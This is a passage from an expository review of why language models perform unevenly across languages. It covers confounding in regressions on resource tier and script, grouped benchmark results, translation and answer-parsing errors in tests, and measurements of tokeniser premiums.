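History influences both a language's script and its amount of text, which in turn affects the score. Holding the amount of text fixed blocks this path between script and score, even though text does not affect script and so is not a common cause of both. This assumes that script does not affect the amount of text. If people write less online because phones support their script badly, any resulting drop in the score is part of script's total effect, and controlling for text removes it from the estimate.

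Holding tokenisation fixed can also create a false difference between scripts. Suppose a researcher compares only languages with a token premium of 1.3. A language in Devanagari needs more merges, and so more text, to reach 1.3 than one in the Latin script. The Devanagari languages in this comparison therefore tend to have more text, which makes the script look better than it is. Controlling for text as well solves this, but other causes that affect both tokenisation and performance may remain. For example, a company that cares about its Hindi-speaking customers may both improve the tokeniser for Hindi and choose better Hindi training text, and outsiders cannot measure how much it cares.

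Cinelli and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, the pattern reverses. When a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

One regression can't estimate every effect in the table. If it includes text, script and the token premium, its coefficient for script is a direct effect, while its coefficient for text leaves out the benefit that comes from improving the tokeniser. Comparing the two coefficients to see which cause matters more is what statisticians call the "table 2 fallacy". *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) adds that a control's coefficient may partly reflect the effects of other variables it correlates with, even when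 the control is valid.

### What a coarse tier leaves uncontrolled

Even the right control fails if it is too coarse. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that accuracy depends only on the amount of text:

accuracy = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(T)

T is the amount of training text in billions of tokens, and a token represents the same amount of content in every language. Each tenfold increase in text adds 10 points, and script has no effect. The mid tier contains six languages.

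| Script | Tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 5 | 57.0 |
| Latin | 10 | 60.0 |
| Latin | 20 | 63.0 |
| Other | 1.25 | 51.0 |
| Other | 2.5 | 54.0 |
| Other | 5 | 57.0 |

The Latin-script languages average 10 billion tokens and the others 2.5 billion. (These are geometric averages, which suit a logarithmic scale.) A study that controls for tier compares the two groups and finds 60.0% against 54.0%. It reports a script effect of 6 points, but the whole difference comes from text:

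10 × log₁₀(10 / 2.5) = 10 × log₁₀(4) = 6.0

This is **residual confounding**, confounding that remains because the control measures the confounder too coarsely. All six languages are in the same tier, so controlling for tier changed nothing.

With the logarithm of the token count in place of tier, the regression attributes 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 points of the gap to text and none to script, because accuracy within each script group rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The table shows this directly, since the two languages with 5 billion tokens both score 57.0%.

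For decades, medical statisticians have argued against cutting continuous measures into groups. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, a guide for users of a large health study, lists the drawbacks as lost information, implausible jumps at the boundaries, arbitrary cut-off points, and more false and missed findings. The benefits it lists are mainly that groups are easy to explain and to compare with earlier work, which are also the best reasons for keeping resource tiers. Splitting a normally distributed variable at its median loses about 36% of its variance. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on sex and gender in health research, estimates residual confounding from the drop in explained variance when a two-way split replaces a continuous measure. Researchers who have token counts could do the same for resource tiers.

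Coarse groups can also make an effect seem to vary when it does not, a problem described in *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*. Suppose that in the low tier the Latin-script languages average 1 billion tokens and the others 50 million. The gap between them would be 10 × log₁₀(20) = 13 points, compared with 6 in the mid tier. A study would conclude that script matters about twice as much for low-resource languages as for mid-resource ones, although it matters for neither. This can happen whenever the tiers are wider at the bottom, and the lowest Joshi class is the most mixed.

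### When the token counts are wrong

Replacing tiers with token counts helps only if the counts are accurate. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, demonstrate this with ice cream sales. More people drown in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because people swim more and eat more ice cream in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 days, drownings and ice cream sales had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to nearly zero (−0.02).

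Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature and the rest was noise. With this control, the correlation fell only to 0.33. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, and in 92% of the runs the regression found a link between ice cream and drowning that heat did not explain.

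A larger sample makes this worse, because extra data makes the leftover confounding easier to detect. They calculated how often a regression would find such a false effect at the usual threshold, where the rate should be 5%. With 3,000 observations, a reliability of 0.4 and modest correlations of 0.3, the rate was 48%. With 30,000 observations it was 76%, although the correlations were only 0.2. Even a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists consider good, gave a rate of 25% in the larger sample. The rate usually peaks at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7, since very noisy measures hide every relationship and very reliable ones control for the confounder properly.

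The same happens in the language example. Put two languages in place of each of the six, and suppose that the records double the true token count for one and halve it for the other. The reliability within each script group is then 0.4. The regression now finds that a tenfold increase in text adds only 4 points instead of 10, so it attributes only 2.4 of the 6 points to text. The other 3.6 points come back as an effect of script. In general, for random errors of this kind:

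false script effect = 6.0 × (1 − reliability)

If the counts have a reliability of 0.8, 1.2 points reappear. If their reliability is zero, they contain no information, and the result is the same 6 points as with tier alone.

Errors in real data also vary with script, which makes them harder to correct. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) measured the **byte premium** of 1,155 languages, which is like the token premium but counts bytes. The premiums range from below 0.75 to above 5. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian contains about as much as 230 megabytes of English. Measuring training data in bytes therefore greatly overstates how much Georgian content a model was trained on.

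Suppose the non-Latin languages in the example have a byte premium of 2, the Latin ones have a premium of 1, and the researchers count bytes without random error. A non-Latin language with 2.5 billion tokens' worth of text then appears to have 5 billion. Controlling for the byte-based figure leaves a false script effect of 10 × log₁₀(2) = 3.0 points. If the non-Latin languages had Georgian's premium instead, the false effect would be 6.4 points, slightly more than the one left by controlling for tier alone. Adding more languages would not reduce the false effect.

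Counting tokens doesn't avoid the problem, because token premiums differ between languages too. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) reject character, word and token counts as measures of how much information a text contains, and suggest that sentence counts are less distorted. Adjusting for byte premiums seems sensible, but the evidence that it helps is weak so far. Arnett and colleagues found that adjusted amounts of training data predicted models' scores slightly better than the reported amounts did, but the improvement could have been chance (p = 0.13).

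The adjustment may also remove too much. Arnett and Bergen found that languages like Turkish, which build long words from many parts, no longer had a significant disadvantage once the training data was adjusted for byte premiums. Poelman and colleagues object that the study also changed the tokenisers, the models and the languages, so the adjustment may not be what closed the gap. They also argue that a writing system reflects the structure of the language it records, so a correction for bytes may partly correct for grammar. To test the adjustment, they propose training pairs of models that differ only in whether the amount of text includes it.

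### Combinations that do not exist

A regression can separate the effect of tier from that of script only where the same scripts occur in several tiers. Üstün and colleagues list the script and tier of the 101 languages in Aya, and most of those scripts occur in only one tier.

| Tiers | Scripts |
|---|---|
| High, mid and low | Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic |
| High and low | Devanagari |
| Mid and low | Hebrew |
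| High only | Chinese, Japanese, Korean |
| Mid only | Bengali, Georgian, Greek, Tamil, Thai |
| Low only | Armenian, Burmese, Ge'ez (Amharic), Gujarati, Gurmukhi (Punjabi), Kannada, Khmer, Lao, Malayalam, Odia, Sinhala, Telugu |

No high-resource language uses the Khmer script, so no data can show how well a model would perform on such a language. A regression with tier and script will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolation. It takes the difference between tiers among languages in Latin, Cyrillic and the few other scripts that span tiers, and assumes that the same difference would apply to Khmer.

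Each of the 20 scripts that occur in only one tier is also used by only one language in the list, so the regression cannot separate the effect of the script from that of the language.

Arnett and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to predict byte premiums for new languages. Their most detailed formula, which included script and language family, had a typical error of 0.26 for languages in common scripts, but 0.77 for languages in scripts used by fewer than five languages in their data. A simpler formula, which used only the type of writing system and how varied the characters are, was more accurate for the rare scripts, with a typical error of 0.59.

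Merging scripts into Latin and non-Latin fills the gaps. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), a study of which language to use for the worked examples in a prompt, has both high- and low-resource languages in each group. But the non-Latin group combines Greek, which uses two bytes per letter, with Khmer, which uses three. Alternatively, researchers can compare tiers only within each of the Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic scripts. This gives a more reliable answer, but only for those scripts.

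Where all the combinations exist but some are rare, the problem is **collinearity**, which means the predictors vary so closely together that the data contain little information about their separate effects. In the six-language example, script accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of the token count. The margin of error on the script effect is therefore about 1.6 times what it would be if the two were unrelated. If script accounted for 95% of the variation, the margin would be 4.5 times as wide as in the unrelated case.

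Collinearity makes an estimate less precise but does not bias it. Dropping the token count would narrow the margin of error but bring back the false 6 points. Researchers should drop a control only if they do not need it to block a path. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of a variable that affects the supposed cause but has no other connection to the outcome. Controlling for it removes no bias and uses up variation that the estimate needs.

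### Related languages

Related languages share many features because they inherited them from the same ancestor or borrowed them from the same neighbours, but standard regressions treat each language as a separate piece of evidence. Statisticians call this **Galton's problem**, after Francis Galton, who raised it about comparisons between cultures. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example that countries with more Nobel prizes also have more IKEA stores, mainly because both are concentrated in northern Europe.

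Jäger (2025), in *Computational Typology*, found that across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers also have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39. The evidence for this correlation looks very strong if the languages are treated as independent observations. Jäger then fitted a model that separates differences between language families from differences within them. The correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. If having more speakers gave a language more sounds, languages with more speakers should also have more sounds than smaller languages in the same family, and they do not.

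Studies of AI models face the same problem. Six of the ten Cyrillic-script languages in the Aya list are Slavic. If the scores of related languages have a correlation of 0.5, these six give as much information about the average as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 1.7 unrelated languages. A model can also use Russian text to learn Ukrainian, so the scores depend on each other directly as well as through shared ancestry. Adding test questions does not help, because the number of languages stays the same. The 250 maths problems of *DeepSEA* in 12 languages give 3,000 answers per model, but these still cover only 12 languages.

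Language family may matter less for AI performance than it does for grammar. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on questions about different languages and compared how well features of each language predicted accuracy. For all three models, measures of resources were the best predictors and language family was the worst. But the other predictors included region and linguistic distance from English, which both vary by family, so the analysis probably attributed some of the similarity between related languages to them instead.

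The usual remedy is to add language family to the regression, as Jäger did, but this only partly solves the problem because it treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* reviewed 100 papers comparing countries and found that few controlled for such links between countries, and that the usual methods still produce too many false findings.

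Controlling for language family also leaves fewer scripts to compare. The Indo-Aryan languages in the Aya list use seven scripts, none of them Latin, so they cannot be used to compare Devanagari with Latin. The Turkic languages are more useful because the list includes Uzbek in the Latin alphabet and Kazakh in Cyrillic, both in the mid tier. A fair comparison would still require knowing how much text in each language the model was trained on.

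## Benchmark scores grouped by tier and script

Most of the evidence for the two popular explanations, resource tier and writing system, comes from tables that average scores over groups of languages and control for nothing else. The averages usually fall from higher resource tiers to lower ones, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the test and on which languages are in each group.

### Scores by resource tier

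*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) has the widest coverage. It tests six families of open models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one ending, and only one is grammatical, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

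The languages fall into four tiers by their number of tokens in Common Crawl. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model in each family before and after post-training, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The last column gives the standard deviation across languages for Gemma-3-27B before post-training.

| Tier | Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before (%) | After (%) | Spread |
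|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super high | Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 0.6 |
| High | 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 2.3 |
| Mid | 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 9.5 |
| Low or zero | 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 22.1 |

Accuracy falls with each step down the resource tiers in every model family. Chen and Jumelet also fitted accuracy to the logarithm of a web-text count instead of the tiers. A tenfold increase in text was associated with about 6 more points of accuracy, and the amount of text and model size together explained between 54% and 65% of the variation. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

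da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, held more of the test fixed. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, an article and a set of questions about it. The questions and the models' answers were always in English, and only the language of the article changed. The 150 articles came from the publications of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose volunteers translate them into hundreds of languages. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

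The models averaged 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 less across versions of it in 16 other languages. With the Portuguese version, a separate baseline, they scored 0.061 lower than with the English one. The table groups the gaps by Joshi class and omits Ayacucho Quechua, which has no clear class.

| Joshi class | Languages | Average gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Portuguese, Basque | 0.063 |
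| 3 | Georgian, Cebuano | 0.070 |
| 2 | Icelandic, Maltese, Haitian Creole, Swahili, Xhosa, Amharic | 0.065 |
| 1 | Nepali, Samoan, Guarani, Malagasy, Aymara | 0.085 |
| 0 | Fon | 0.104 |

Across these 16 languages, the rank correlation between class and gap was −0.594, so languages in higher classes tended to have smaller gaps. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.848 to −0.138, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

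Portuguese, a class 4 language, already shows more than three-quarters of the average gap to English. The scoring probably explains part of this. The reference answers are in English, and most of the questions and answers were written from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can match more of the reference words by reusing the article's wording. Consistent with this, the raw gap was largest on questions about a fact stated in the text (0.242) and much smaller on questions about an article's purpose (0.044). No other language has this advantage, so the differences between classes are more trustworthy than the gap to English.

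The choice of articles may also make the differences between classes look smaller than they are. Religious writing is a large part of the web text available in many small languages, so the models may have been unusually well prepared for this test. For Fon, the gap was 0.026 larger on articles published after the models' training data ended than on older ones, compared with only 0.004 in class 4. Da Silva and Eicher repeated the test with three of the models on passages from FLORES-200, a non-religious translation benchmark. The languages ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.76), with Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua again at the bottom.

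The difference between tiers can also change with the length of the text. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) presents ONERULER, a test in 26 languages. In most of its tasks, a model has to find a number hidden in a book, or report that there is no such number. The paper tests six models from 2024 and early 2025, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, o3-mini-high and Llama 3.3, on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

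At 8,000 tokens, the five languages with the largest Wikipedias scored 11 points higher than the five with the smallest. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was 34 points. The paper's text describes these scores as accuracy over the whole benchmark, but the graph's caption limits them to the simplest task, which has a single hidden number.

Kim and colleagues gave each model the same number of tokens in every language, so sequence length can't explain the differences between languages in their main results. One of their Tamil documents takes 42,124 tokens with Gemini's tokeniser and 103,990 with Qwen's. If they had held the text constant instead, a model might have done worse in Tamil just because it had a longer sequence to search. With the number of tokens fixed, languages that need more tokens for the same content have less text to search. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers use too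 little low-resource text when they train models to handle long documents, but they could not check this.

### How the choice of languages changes the averages

The average of 65.3% for Chen and Jumelet's lowest tier describes few of its languages well. Gemma-3-27B scored 97.3% in Middle French, which is above the high tier's average, and 84.5% in Wolof. It got 2 of 12 pairs right in Warlpiri and 1 of 9 in Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil. Each language counts equally, so Tupinambá's 9 pairs affect the average as much as Church Slavonic's 4,166. When Chen and Jumelet kept only the tier's 12 languages with the most pairs, Gemma's average rose from 66.7% to 72.0%.

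Middle French is in the lowest tier because hardly any web pages are labelled as Middle French. A model trained on a great deal of modern French evidently does well on Middle French without such pages. Gothic, Hittite and ancient Egyptian are in the same tier, but none of them has a large modern relative nearly as close as modern French is to Middle French.

In one of Chen and Jumelet's comparisons, the order of two tiers depends on which languages are included. They measured how much a model's accuracy improves when the test sentence follows a short introduction in the same language, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German". Post-trained models gained an average of 2.1 points in the lowest tier and 2.4 in the mid tier. For 13 languages in the lowest tier, however, the researchers had no full translation of the introduction and used a shorter phrase or an attested quotation.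 Without those 13, the lowest tier's gain is 2.8 points, which is more than the mid tier's. The order of the tiers by accuracy itself does not change, so this does not undermine the first table.

The order can also depend on the arithmetic. Post-training lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy by 5.4 points in the mid tier and 5.0 in the lowest, so the mid tier lost more. But a model that starts close to 50% has little to lose. Chen and Jumelet therefore divided the loss by the distance from chance:

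relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 50)

On this measure, the lowest tier lost more, 20.6% against 16.1%, but the two tiers' margins of error overlap. The calculation has to exclude 12 languages in which the model started at or below chance.

With fewer languages, a single exception can change the pattern. In da Silva and Eicher's results, class 2 has a smaller gap than class 3, contrary to the general trend. This is largely because Swahili's gap is only about 0.045, smaller than that of Portuguese, which is two classes higher. Without Swahili, the class 2 average rises to about 0.069, almost the same as class 3's. Class 3 consists of Georgian and Cebuano, and Cebuano is probably in that class because of a bot. Aymara, in class 1, has a slightly larger gap than Fon, the only language in class 0.

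ONERULER has exceptions among the high-resource languages. On the search tasks with the two longest text lengths, Polish came first with 88%, English sixth with 83.9% and Chinese fourth from last with 62.1%. Kim and colleagues call a language low-resource if its Wikipedia has fewer than 250,000 articles, which applies to Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil. All four are in the bottom six, but at least one of them did better than Chinese, since only three languages scored below it. The Aya scheme puts Hindi in its high tier, so under that scheme Hindi and Chinese would both be high-resource languages with some of the weakest results.

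The ONERULER researchers could not explain the Chinese result. A lack of training text is an unlikely reason, since the developers of the Qwen models put particular emphasis on Chinese. ONERULER hides its numbers in a different book for each language, so the result may reflect a Chinese book that is harder to search than the Polish one, rather than the language itself. Quirks of individual models also affect the ranking. At 128,000 tokens, o3-mini-high scored 92% in Polish but only 67% in English, although it presumably trained on far more English.

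### Scores by script

The evidence on script is more limited, because most scripts have only one or two languages in any test. Da Silva and Eicher included three languages in non-Latin scripts (Amharic, Georgian and Nepali) and found no conclusive link between script and the performance gap. Kim and colleagues found the weakest results mostly in languages that use neither Latin nor Cyrillic script, but Sesotho and Swahili, which use Latin script, were also near the bottom.

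Moskvina, Montero and colleagues examined script more directly in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026). They wrote 40 short scenarios in 12 languages, each with a yes-or-no question. In one scenario, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question 120 times, and 40 native speakers of each language took the same test.

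| Language | Script | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 94 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| Italian | Latin | 89 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| German | Latin | 87 | 82 | 88 | 94 |
| Catalan | Latin | 92 | 87 | 77 | 94 |
| Dutch | Latin | 77 | 89 | 85 | 95 |
| Turkish | Latin | 78 | 85 | 88 | 96 |
| English | Latin | 82 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 81 | 91 | 90 | 97 |
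| Chinese | Chinese | 89 | 86 | 73 | 97 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 77 | 79 | 74 | 95 |
| Greek | Greek | 72 | 66 | 63 | 94 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 59 | 59 | 51 | 98 |

Averaged over the three models, the Latin-script languages score 86% and the non-Latin-script languages 74%. Without Greek and Japanese, the non-Latin average rises to 82% and the difference shrinks from 12 points to 4. Russian scores slightly above the Latin-script average, and Chinese does as well as English.

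Moskvina and colleagues also found that a language's size mattered more in non-Latin scripts than in the Latin script. In a regression that included each language's distance from English and Spanish, the size coefficients for non-Latin scripts were 0.6 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Grok-3 and 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.05, 0.08 and −0.25 for the Latin script. They conclude that languages in non-Latin scripts need much more data to reach the same accuracy.

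But "size" here means the number of speakers, which is a poor guide to the amount of data. Moskvina and colleagues attribute the low Greek and Japanese scores to script combined with limited data. That is hard to accept for Japanese, a class 5 language. People who took the test in Japanese scored 98%, so the questions were at least answerable. Some feature of Japanese grammar, or of how these scenarios use it, seems at least as likely an explanation.

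The evidence for the effect of size is also much weaker than it appears from the reported statistics. The regression accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for differences between languages that the other variables do not capture. It therefore treats the 4,800 answers in Greek as independent observations, although its coefficient for non-Latin scripts depends on only five languages, each with its own script.

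### Errors in the tests

The test itself can also cause a gap between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examines MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points even though French has enormous amounts of text. Peter and colleagues found two main causes.

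Some translations changed the problem. A question about how many girls are not in the girl scouts lost its "not" in German. In another, "5 less" became "5 times less". The program that reads the final number from a model's answer also assumed English conventions. In French, two thousand is written as 2.000, which the program read as 2. In Bengali, Gemma-3-27B often answered in Bengali numerals, which the program could not convert. The model scored 45.2% with this program and 86.4% on the same questions with a better one.

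After Peter and colleagues made corrections, GPT-5's gap between English and French was 1.2 points, or three questions. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no language was more than 2 points behind the best one.

Their full results also make it possible to check whether the errors are worse in lower tiers, which would falsely look like an effect of resources. The table averages results across all 11 models they tested.

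| Language | Aya tier | Gap to English before | Gain from corrected questions | Gain from better answer reading | Gap to English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | high | 12.6 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Japanese | high | 8.7 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | high | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | high | 5.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| German | high | 5.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Russian | high | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
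| Bengali | mid | 13.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Thai | mid | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Telugu | low | 9.5 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Swahili | low | 8.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 5.3 |

(English also gained 1.9 points, because Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the original questions.)

Correcting the questions added an average of 6.2 points in the six high-tier languages and 5.5 in the other four, so the errors were not worse in the lower tiers. The corrections made the gaps much smaller but the tier pattern clearer. Before them, the average gap was 6.8 points in the high tier and 8.9 in the rest, and French was further behind than Swahili. Afterwards, the averages were 1.3 and 3.8, and every mid- or low-tier language had a larger gap than every high-tier one.

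The corrected scores are probably a little too favourable. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most of the strong models got wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate these questions, and repeated the process if the models still failed. A correct translation that the models found hard could therefore have been replaced with an easier one. This can't explain all of the improvement, since the mistranslations they list are real and the fix to how answers were read did not depend on retranslation. Some gaps also remained after the corrections, with the open model GPT OSS 20B solving only 81.2% of the problems in Swahili, against 99.6% in English.

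Professionals translated MGSM, and its languages are all fairly large, so translation quality could still fall in smaller languages or in machine-translated tests. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate a dozen English benchmarks into 60 other languages, and people rated the results in 15 of them. On a 1-to-5 scale for preserving meaning, Japanese (4.10) and Chinese (4.36) scored lowest, below Thai (4.86), Indonesian (4.86) and Tagalog (4.74). Raters gave a human translation into Japanese almost the same score, so they may just have been stricter. Either way, these ratings show no drop in translation quality from the high tier to the middle one.

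The human ratings cover 15 languages, hardly any of them in the lowest tier, so they cannot settle whether translation errors affect scores in that tier. For languages outside the 15, MuBench relies on GPT-4o's ratings of its own translations, which are a poor substitute for human ratings. Among the 15, GPT-4o rated its Japanese translations highest for natural wording, while people rated them lowest. Translation errors that get worse in the smallest languages could therefore still account for part of the gaps MuBench measures.

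Even with good translations, the size of a gap depends on the test. In MuBench, GPT-4o's average over all languages was 1.6 points below its English score on choosing the right ending for a story, but 10.8 points below on HellaSwag, which also asks for the most plausible continuation. It scored nearly 98% on the easier story test, which left little room for a difference. Very hard tests also hide gaps. An early-stage version of Gemma-3-12B scored 1.2 points higher on average than in English on a set of difficult science questions, but its score was 24%, about what guessing would give.

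### What grouped averages leave open

Chen and Jumelet measure resources by web text, da Silva and Eicher by Joshi class, and Kim and colleagues by size of Wikipedia. All three studies find lower scores where resources are scarcer, and the corrected MGSM scores show the same trend. The trend is therefore unlikely to come from a single faulty measure or test.

The drop in average scores between tiers does not establish its cause, because the tiers differ in much more than the amount of text. Chen and Jumelet's top tier consists of English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Russian and Spanish. All seven are Indo-European languages of Europe, six use the Latin script, and a model can draw on any of them to learn the others. The lowest tier includes languages of the Amazon, an Australian language and several that nobody has spoken for centuries. The averages would fall in much the same way whether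 the models lacked text in those languages, lacked text in related ones, or split words in those languages badly into tokens.

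## Measurements of tokenisers across languages

Poor tokenisation is one possible cause of the performance gaps between languages, and researchers can measure it directly. The same content takes many more tokens in some languages than in others, but it is much less clear that this explains why models are less accurate in some languages.

### The first surveys

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) introduced the token premium and measured it for 17 tokenisers. The measurements used FLORES-200, about 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia with human translations into 200 languages. GPT-4's tokeniser needed 1.5 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, 2.6 times for Bulgarian, 3 times for Arabic and 15 times for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you", which consists of a consonant and three attached marks,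 takes nine tokens, while the English word takes one.

Tokenisers also reflect quirks in their training text. GPT-2's tokeniser had a single token for the Japanese name of Zeus but used three for 言, the common character for "say". The tokeniser of MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, had a premium of only 1.2 for Odia, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4's. Feeding a model raw bytes would still leave languages unequal, because a text in Burmese or Tibetan has more than four times as many bytes as its Chinese translation.

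Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, examined the tokeniser that ChatGPT used at the time. Languages with a script of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in the Latin script. A shortage of text did not fully explain this, because low-resource languages in the Latin script appeared less fragmented than mid-resource languages in other scripts. OpenAI had not published its training data, so Ahia and colleagues ranked languages by their amount of text in CC100, a public web collection.

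Ahia and colleagues then trained their own tokenisers on translations of the same text, so that every language supplied the same content. The token counts still differed, even with a vocabulary of 50,000, and small vocabularies hurt most scripts more than they hurt Latin or Korean. They concluded that some of the inequality comes from the languages and scripts themselves. They used only one language per script, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of language and script.

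### How tokenisers have changed

*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared the tokenisers of 24 models released between 2019 and 2025, using Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. Some of the models share a tokeniser, including all five sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the average number of characters per token for six of the tokenisers. A higher number means fewer tokens for the same text.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | English | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Thai |
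|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,256 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The number of tokens needed for English text has hardly changed since 2019, but it has fallen sharply for Hindi and Thai. Hindi text that took GPT-2 100 tokens takes Gemma 2 about 30, and Thai text that took GPT-2 100 tokens takes Gemma 2 about 20. A large vocabulary alone is not enough to shorten Hindi text this much. Qwen2.5 has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3.1 but still splits Hindi almost into single characters.

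Chiu's comparisons between languages are less reliable. According to the abstract, GPT-2 used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, and newer tokenisers have reduced the gap to less than four times. But the second figure is for tokens per character, and Gemma 2 still uses 26 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English. The per-character ratios also seem to contain an error. Chiu reports that GPT-2 uses 14.9 times as many tokens per character in Russian as in English, but the characters per token in the table imply a ratio of 5. The Russian ratios are almost three times too high for every tokeniser, so the Russian sample was probably almost three times as long as the English one.

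Counting tokens in translations of the same text avoids this problem. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) used FLORES-200 to measure premiums for the languages of India. The last column of the table is for a model that Sarvam AI built for Indian languages.

| Language | Script | Aya tier | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | high | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
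| Bengali | Bengali | mid | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | Tamil | mid | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Telugu | Telugu | low | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia | Odia | low | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Mizo | Latin | not in Aya | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | not in Aya | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokeniser cut the premium for Telugu by more than three-quarters, but it left Odia's at five and slightly raised Santali's. Telugu and Odia are in the same resource tier, and both scripts use three bytes per character, so neither grouping predicts the difference between them.

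The advantage of the Latin script also depends on the tokeniser. Mizo has by far the lowest premium in the table with GPT-4's tokeniser but almost the highest with Sarvam's, even though its own premium barely changes from one tokeniser to another. This stability is probably because pieces learned from English and other Latin-script languages fit Mizo moderately well, and few tokenisers have pieces specific to it.

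*The Invisible Language Tax* covers more of the world, using translations of English news into 124 languages and varieties. The median language had a premium of between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokeniser. Khmer's premium ranged from 2.4 with Gemma 3's tokeniser to 14.3 with Mistral's. Wolof, a West African language written in Latin letters and with little web text, had a premium of between 1.6 and 1.8. With Qwen3's tokeniser, Hindi's premium was 4.6, far above Wolof's, the same pattern that Ahia and colleagues found in 2023. With OpenAI's newer tokeniser, both languages had a premium of 1.6.

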